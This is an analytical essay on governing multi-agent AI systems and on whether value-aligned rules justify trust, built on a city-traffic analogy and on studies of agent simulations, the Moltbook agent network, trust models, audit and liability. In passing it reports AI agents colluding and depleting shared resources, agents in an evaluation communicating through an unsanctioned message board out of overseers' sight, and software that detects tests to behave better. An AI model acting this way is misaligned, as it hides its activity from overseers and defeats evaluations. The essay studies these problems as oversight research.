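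Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is modest because the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Self-government did almost nothing when fish were scarce. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and Prandi (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, found a similar limit among agents that share an energy reserve without such laws. GPT, Gemini and Grok agents all preserved the reserve while it could meet demand and overdrew it when it could not.

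The agents in Rehm's fishery proposed laws that might have saved the group, but voted nearly all of them down. Laws that would immediately expel a member made up 17 per cent of proposals, and only 1.6 per cent of those passed. Many were also badly designed. On the most depleted lake, 91 of 118 such proposals would have expelled at least two members at once, though a full lake could have fed four of the five.

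Communities with extended reasoning and those with shared savings had the same success rate, 27.5 per cent. Rehm's main measure counts starvation as failure but not expulsion. All 11 successful communities with extended reasoning had reduced their membership, while 10 of the 11 with shared savings kept all five members. As in the tax society, two institutions can have the same score but opposite effects on their weakest members.

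Rehm also took a law from one run and asked agents to vote on versions of it. When the law would expel a member at once and the preview named that member, 8.3 per cent voted for it. When the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, the preview showed no effects and 54.7 per cent voted for it. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the usual summary mentioned the removal in their reasons, so the voters had not overlooked it. Agents may therefore treat a published rule differently depending on how it is presented.

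Written principles had little effect in the Cournot market but a large effect in the voting experiment. On another sample ballot, under severe scarcity, 91 per cent of agents accepted their own expulsion after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent after a sentence about self-interest. These votes had no consequences for the agents, and nobody was rewarding them for profit round after round. A principle may have more influence on a single decision than in a long competition for money. Neither experiment shows that instructions always fail or that they can replace enforcement.

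### A network that nobody designed

The experiments have clear boundaries and a researcher in charge. OpenClaw, by contrast, is agent software that people run on their own machines. It appeared in late 2025. Its agents can get new skills from a public registry and talk to each other on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, puts the number of registered Moltbook agents at more than 770,000, though only about 12 per cent were active in the period he cites.

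Ruan asks which institutions this network has and which it lacks. He starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's argument that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into four, and each of those into four again, to produce a checklist of 64 items. He then uses public documents to mark each item as present or absent.

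By this count, the network has at most 19 per cent of what it needs, or about 12 items. These are mainly technical and include a skill registry, ways for agents to find one another, and payment systems. Institutions for making collective decisions and maintaining shared values are the weakest. Ruan finds no working connections between the institutions, so he regards even the 19 per cent as potential rather than functioning governance. He reports the same pattern in other infrastructure for agents, such as digital wallets and labour markets.

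The percentage is imprecise, since Ruan's own range runs from 17 to 30 per cent depending on the method of counting. The checklist gives "kinship and socialization" as many items as the enforcement of rules, although software agents may not need an equivalent of the family. Ruan also treats security failures, such as 1,184 malicious skills and the exposure of 1.5 million access tokens, as symptoms of missing institutions, though ordinary software companies suffer breaches too. The checklist is more useful for finding gaps than for measuring how well the network is governed.

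Some of the gaps have technical remedies. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (Johnson, 2026) presents a filter for a knowledge base that agents share. The filter withholds material from agents whose stated purpose or location does not permit them to use it. In a test on artificial data, the unfiltered system sent 158 notifications, of which 78 broke a rule. The filtered system sent only the 80 permitted ones. This is a form of regimentation, and it works only if agents state their purpose and location truthfully.

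Field studies suggest that Moltbook also has informal norms. *MoltNet* (2026) finds that most Moltbook communities have recognisable posting patterns, and that agents object in words when others break them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) finds that agents often post instructions for others to carry out, and that risky instructions are more likely to draw replies that enforce a norm. The paper interprets this as early evidence of regulation without a central authority.

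But agents that learned from human conversation could produce such replies out of habit. *Form Without Function* (2026) objects that earlier studies did not test whether the communities work as communities, for example by keeping to a topic or filtering out poor material. It also cites a separate analysis of 19,802 posts that found coordinated bot networks and attempts at manipulation. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* covers what agents wrote, not what they did on their owners' machines, so it cannot show whether a warning stopped any agent from following a dangerous instruction.

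## When value-aligned rules justify trusting the system

Consider again the resident who never drives but wants to know whether an ambulance will reach her in time. City officials tell her that the traffic rules serve safety and have a high alignment score. To conclude from this that she can rely on the traffic system, she needs five premises:

1. The value function measures what she cares about.
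2. The rules score well in the model, and not only on average.
3. The model predicts how real drivers and self-driving cars behave.
4. The city can enforce the rules in operation.
5. The good result lasts.

If all five premises hold, the system is trustworthy in the respect that matters to her, and her trust is warranted. If one fails, ambulances may still arrive on time, but the score no longer gives her a reason to expect it. Even if she is 90 per cent sure of each premise, she should be only 59 per cent sure that all five hold, assuming her doubts are independent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

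### Whose concerns the formula measures

Suppose the city scores safety by the number of serious accidents. It narrows the streets and adds speed bumps, and serious accidents fall from 40 to 25 a year. This raises the safety score but delays ambulances by three minutes. The score is accurate, but it doesn't measure what the resident relies on. The tax society had a similar flaw, since norms that scored 0.95 for equality let most evaders end up as the richest agents.

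Adding ambulance times to the formula would help this resident, but her neighbour may worry about noise or lorries. Noriega and Plaza expect the stakeholders to agree on how to measure each value. They define users as individuals who enter the system for their own purposes, although their examples include residents who want quiet streets. A person who never enters the system may have no one representing her when the stakeholders choose the indicators. A vote may not protect her either if she is in the minority, as with the redistribution rule.

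The designers' best reply is to claim less. No formula has to capture everything a person values, because she relies on the system for something in particular. Noriega and Plaza recommend assessing a system by the representations of a value that suit individual stakeholders, as well as by the agreed one. Centeio Jorge and colleagues refine their definition of trust in a way that supports this. Their first formula treats trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party alone, and the refined one is

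*T*(*x*, *y*) = *B*ₓ(*TW*ᵧ(*x*)),

where *TW*ᵧ(*x*) is the trustworthiness of *y* towards *x* in particular. They add the *x* because benevolence and integrity depend on both parties, while ability depends only on the trusted one. Applied to a whole system, this means that the same traffic rules can be trustworthy for a car manufacturer and untrustworthy for the resident. A single safety score is then of little use to her. Separate figures for accidents, ambulance times and noise in each district would let her check the thing she depends on.

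### A good average can hide rare disasters

The tax society's alignment score was an average over 500 simulated runs. Suppose the city computes its score in the same way, and each run represents one day. A day scores 1 if ambulances arrive on time, somewhat less if they are slightly late, and −1 if gridlock stops one. If 97.5 per cent of days score 1 and 2.5 per cent score −1, the average is 0.975 − 0.025 = 0.95. Even with this high average, gridlock stops an ambulance on about nine days a year.

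A search for the highest average would even choose these rules over safer ones. The table compares them with rules under which ambulances are always slightly late and every day scores 0.9.

| Rules | Average score | Average of the worst 5% of days | Days per year with a blocked ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but fragile | 0.95 | 0 | 9 |
| Slower but steady | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Designers can deal with this by reporting the worst runs along with the average, or by making a blocked ambulance a critical state that must never occur. A disaster too rare to appear in any run is harder to deal with. If gridlock stops an ambulance on one day in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 runs will include no such day (0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61).

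A clean record therefore only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* runs without a failure, then, the designers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 500 runs, the limit is 0.6 per cent, or about two days a year. To limit blocked ambulances to one day in ten years, they would need about 11,000 clean runs.

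The approximation is poor for very small numbers of runs, but the exact equation still works. In the fishery with plenty of fish and no laws, one language model kept everyone alive in all five runs. That record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent.

These limits also hold only if real days resemble the simulated ones. Someone who wants to block ambulances will pick the junction and hour at which the rules are weakest, so the failure rate on randomly chosen days doesn't show what that person could do. Testers have to look for such weaknesses deliberately, as Ng and Shen did when they sent saboteurs into their barter market. And if the simulation misrepresents how people drive, running it more times won't correct the error.

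### Agents that adapt to the rules

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas objected to predicting the effects of a new economic policy from patterns in past data, an objection known as the Lucas critique. The patterns come from decisions that people made under the old policy, and people may decide differently under the new one. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. If a government raised inflation on purpose to create jobs, that pattern could disappear, because workers and firms would come to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly.

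It applies to a city that tests its rules on simulated drivers. Suppose that last year, whenever roadworks slowed a short cut past a school, drivers moved to the main road. The city's simulation therefore predicts that a 2-euro charge on the short cut will have the same effect. Once the charge exists, developers retrain their navigation software to avoid charges, and it sends the cars down a free side street next to the ambulance station. The data were accurate, but they described how the software routed cars before it had to deal with a charge.

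Learning agents may make the problem worse than people do. A driver takes weeks to find a new route and tell his friends, while one software update can redirect thousands of cars overnight. The tax society's high scores are not evidence about such agents, because nobody in it could choose whether to pay.

Economists responded to Lucas's critique by modelling what people want and what they can do, which a policy is less likely to change, and then predicting what those people would decide under the new policy. Some of the earlier cases follow this approach. The apple gatherers learned afresh in each environment, and Morales and colleagues looked for driving norms that no self-interested car would abandon. If the city knew what the delivery van gains from its shortcut, it could predict how the van would respond to any fine and any number of cameras.

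This reply works only if the modellers know the agents' goals. Those goals are hard to know when the agents are opaque, yet Noriega and Plaza require a policy simulator to include realistic models of drivers and of self-driving cars from different manufacturers.

The city could ask the manufacturers to connect their actual software to the simulation without revealing the code. Until the next software update, that would remove much of the guesswork about the cars, but not about the human drivers. However, a manufacturer might supply software that detects the test and behaves better during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Results for one program also may not hold for another, since the written ban on collusion reduced it in one language model but not in others. A trial in one district would show how real agents adapt, but they may adapt differently once the rules cover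 the whole city.

### Activity outside the interface

A rule can only influence agents if the operator notices what they do. Designers of online institutions assume the operator will, since everything the participants do passes through the system's interface. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a failure of this assumption in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another during an evaluation used an unsanctioned message board. The assumption therefore has to hold for the whole environment the agents share, including parts the designers never thought of as an interface.

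A traffic system could fail in the same way without anyone breaking a rule. Cars from one manufacturer could exchange messages through the manufacturer's own servers. The city would see where each car is but not these messages. The cars might form convoys that keep the lights green for themselves and hold up everyone on the crossing streets, including ambulances.

Even when the city detects a violation, its response may have no effect. Luck, Munroe and colleagues (2004), in *Trust and Norms for Interaction*, point out that a punishment influences an agent only if it hinders one of the agent's own goals. In their example, people who break a norm to wear fashionable clothes risk social rejection, but this threat doesn't influence those who don't care about being accepted. A fine similarly has little influence on a company that is about to close, or on a program that someone runs anonymously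 from abroad.

Stricter enforcement does not always help. Luck and colleagues classify societies by how strict their norms are, how malicious their members are and how much the members trust one another. The most dangerous combination is lax norms, malicious members and high trust. But strict control of well-meaning members hinders their dealings and brings no real benefit. An operator who cannot see the agents' motives has trouble telling which kind of society it is running. The classification includes no numbers to help the operator decide, and Luck and colleagues leave the search for clearer guidelines to future experiments.

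The city can deal with hidden activity better by measuring the result independently. Hospitals record when ambulances arrive, and no car can improve those records by sending false messages to the traffic system. If ambulances become slower while the official indicators stay good, the city knows that it is missing something. The records do not show who caused the delay, so the city cannot use them to fine anyone, but it can return to the old rules while it investigates.

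### When values and norms drift apart

Rules that work today may not work in five years. Ajmeri and colleagues study this problem using value-norm equilibrium, their term for the state in which a system's norms agree with its members' values. In their account, values motivate members from within and norms from outside. Members can satisfy both when the system is in equilibrium, but otherwise they may have to break a norm to honour a value, or go against a value to follow a norm.

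Like changes in the membership, new technology and new laws can upset the equilibrium. Members may also discover their priorities only when they have to act on them. For example, a rule that requires vaccination is out of date once the pandemic ends. The organisation can then revise its norms, and the members can reconsider their values.

Timing matters because the surroundings, the norms and the values change at different speeds. Members stop taking the norms seriously if the norms lag behind, but they cannot coordinate if the norms change too fast, as would happen if a city reversed its one-way streets every week.

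Counting violations is the natural way to check for drift, but Ajmeri and colleagues warn that existing measures cannot distinguish compliance out of conviction from compliance out of fear of sanctions. Suppose a street is closed to vans in each of two districts, and every van stays out. In the first district, the drivers stay out because children play there. In the second, they care only about money, like the delivery van in the earlier example, and stay out because the expected fine is slightly more than they would gain from the short cut. Seeing no violations, the city concludes that it has more cameras than it needs and removes half of them in both districts. The drivers in the first district still stay out, but every van in the second takes the short cut.

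This is the Lucas critique again, since we can't infer from agents' compliance under one level of enforcement what they will do under another. The city could test this by announcing fewer cameras on a few quiet streets and observing how behavior changes, though it would have to accept some violations.

Compliance can also collapse with little warning. Suppose 100 drivers obey an unpopular rule. One will break it on his own if he loses patience, another will break it once one driver has, a third once two have, and so on. Compliance stays at 100 per cent until the first driver breaks the rule, and then the other 99 follow. Ajmeri and colleagues call such thresholds tipping points. In one kind, changed values force a revision of the norms, and in another, a successful norm permanently changes people's values. They acknowledge that nobody yet has the theories or tools to predict either kind.

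Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes that systems track complaints, patterns of violation, and how fair members think the rules are. It also proposes that systems let members challenge a norm by breaking it in low-risk ways and explaining why. These ideas seem useful, particularly because a complaint can reveal that a rule conflicts with someone's values before that person breaks it.

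Equilibrium would still give the resident less assurance than the word suggests, because it concerns the members of the system, and drivers and manufacturers could be content with rules that delay ambulances. A system can also reach equilibrium because its members' values have adapted to a bad norm. Ajmeri and colleagues consider a state near equilibrium sufficient, rather than aiming for perfect agreement, and say that disobedience can be desirable.

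The designers can answer the worry about drift by pointing out that a reliable system needs a working procedure for noticing problems and revising the rules, rather than fixed rules. But evidence gathered under the old rules counts for less after each revision. If the city ran 11,000 simulations before it changed the tariff, it has to run them again afterwards, and the resident now relies on the people who decide whether to rerun them.

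### Predictions, shared values and institutions

The argument so far treats trust as a prediction, in that the resident trusts the system if she expects ambulances to get through. Much computational work on trust does the same for individual agents. *Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu et al., 2013) sorts the models into four groups, according to whether they use an agent's past behaviour, reports from others, social relationships or organisations.

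Predictions from experience are easy to check but say little about new situations. Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues, in *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness*, criticise models that reduce trust to a single number or to a yes or no, often based only on past experience. They keep the familiar division into competence, benevolence and integrity, but give an exact test for the first two. An agent is competent for a task if its knowledge, skills and resources all reach the levels that the truster requires. It is benevolent enough if, for every value it holds,

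satisfaction under its own plan < satisfaction under the requested plan + the loss it will accept.

Suppose a driver's own route satisfies punctuality to degree 0.8, and pulling over for an ambulance lowers this to 0.6. If the driver will accept a loss of up to 0.3, the condition holds, because 0.8 is less than 0.6 + 0.3. If pulling over would lower it to 0.4, the condition fails, because 0.8 is more than 0.4 + 0.3. The truster has to estimate how much loss the driver will accept, so the test is only as good as that estimate. It still improves on a single number, because it distinguishes drivers who are unable to make way for an ambulance from those who are unwilling to.

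A different approach bases trust on shared values. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, propose it for unfamiliar situations, where past behaviour is of little help. A client who values beauty, for instance, has some reason to trust an architect who also values it, even if they have never worked together. The score is

trust = number of shared values − number of the truster's values that conflict with the other's.

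A passenger cares about safety, comfort, thrift and friendliness, and a driver cares about safety, comfort, luxury, prestige and speed. They share two values, but thrift conflicts with both luxury and prestige. The passenger's trust in the driver is 2 − 1 = 1, because only one of the passenger's values, thrift, conflicts with any of the driver's. The driver's trust in the passenger is 2 − 2 = 0, because two of the driver's values conflict with thrift.

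In a multiagent system, the driver may delegate part of the job. Suppose a mechanic who cares about safety, luxury and patience is to service the car, and patience conflicts with speed. If the driver considers only his own values, the mechanic scores 2 − 1 = 1. Chhogyal and colleagues also define a cautious score, which counts only values that all three share and subtracts every conflict with either the passenger or the driver. The mechanic's cautious score is 1 − 2 = −1. A bolder score counts values that the mechanic shares with either of them and gives 2 − 2 = 0. Whether the passenger should be happy with the mechanic thus depends on whether the driver considers her values. Chhogyal and colleagues admit that adding the scores along a chain of agents does not show whether any of the first agent's values are preserved to the end.

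The method has other gaps. It gives every value the same weight, so a driver who shares the passenger's love of comfort and friendliness but rejects safety would also score 1. It assumes that everyone's values are public and that an agent's action promotes every value the agent considers relevant. Chhogyal and colleagues call both assumptions strong. An agent can also share someone's values but lack the competence to act on them, like an architect who loves beauty but designs ugly houses.

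These gaps matter because a city that advertises value-aligned rules invites residents to trust it as they would a person who shares their values. Rules cannot share values in the way an architect can, so the advertisement is really about the officials and designers who wrote the rules. Residents should judge it by how those people act when safety becomes expensive.

A third basis for trust is an institution that someone can hold to account. Luck and colleagues distinguish trust in individual agents from trust in the society that issues the norms, enforces them and provides redress when someone behaves maliciously. A patient may take a medicine even if she can't predict its effects and doesn't know what its manufacturer values. She relies partly on a regulator that can withdraw the medicine and on courts that can award her damages.

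This kind of trust suits systems of opaque agents because it does not require the resident to understand them. It works better for small, repairable losses, such as an unjustified fine. It cannot replace prediction when the harm is irreversible, since compensation for a late ambulance does not revive a patient who has died. For ambulances, the resident needs evidence that they arrive and an institution with a reason to keep producing that evidence.

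### What design alone cannot add

A system with good rules still needs other arrangements to check those rules, compensate for the damage they cause and hold their authors accountable for mistakes.

**Certification** means that someone other than the designers confirms what the system does. Noriega and Plaza suggest that their method could lead to certificates of value alignment for existing systems. For the resident, a useful certificate would state the indicator, the test conditions and the upper limit on the failure rate, instead of declaring the system "safe". A certificate applies only to the version that was tested, so a city that must obtain a new one every time it revises a norm may leave a bad rule in place. One compromise is to certify a range in advance, such as any fine between 40 and 80 euros, and require a new examination only for changes outside it.

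**Monitoring** uses real days instead of simulated ones. After 1,000 days without a blocked ambulance, the city can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of one on any given day is below about 0.3 per cent, provided that traffic has not changed much. If a new generation of cars arrived a month ago, only about 30 of those days are relevant, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. Monitoring can detect a change for the worse, but it gives strong assurance only when conditions are stable.

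Outside audit is necessary because an operator has an interest in good results, but its value depends on the terms the auditor works under. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation of the July incident, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An auditor that depends on voluntary access will always face this pressure, and a legal right of access would reduce it.

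According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish which models took part in such incidents and which safeguards were active. It also wants them to ask whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so an audit this thorough is possible after a serious failure but not for every rule change.

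**Liability** gives the operator a reason to prevent harm, but as with the delivery van and the closed street, the expected penalty must exceed the gain. Suppose the city saves 100,000 euros a year by not maintaining its road sensors, and this creates a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident for which a court would make it pay damages. Maintenance is then cheaper only if the damages exceed 1 million euros. If the law caps them at 500,000 euros, the city saves money on average by neglecting the sensors, however well it designed the traffic rules.

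Deciding who should pay can be difficult. Noriega and Plaza discuss a software assistant that books a holiday apartment that is listed on a booking site but does not exist. The fault could lie with the traveller who misused the assistant, the company that built it, the company that sold it, or the booking site. They propose dividing a risk into its sources in advance, assigning each party a share, and letting each party insure against its share. A credit limit on the assistant would also limit the loss from any single mistake.

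The hardest cases arise when an agent does something nobody asked it to do. Noriega and Plaza regard these as unsolved, and doubt that granting software legal personhood would solve them. Ajmeri and colleagues take a simpler view, pairing every artificial agent with a person or organisation that answers for it. They hold that the more autonomous the agent is, the more accountable its human partner becomes. The law can assign responsibility this way without settling who caused the harm. Many legal systems, for example, make a dog's owner pay for a bite the owner neither ordered nor expected. A similar rule for agents would give people a reason not to release software they cannot control, but it would not help a victim who cannot find out whose agent it was.

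**Redress** is what the injured person receives, such as compensation, a corrected record, or restored access to the system. Noriega and Plaza also want each harmful event to lead to a review of the plans for preventing the next one, which makes redress a source of evidence as well as a remedy. If an ambulance comes late, the resident or her family can complain whether or not the city included ambulance delays in its safety score. Their complaint may be the first sign that the score left out something people depend on.
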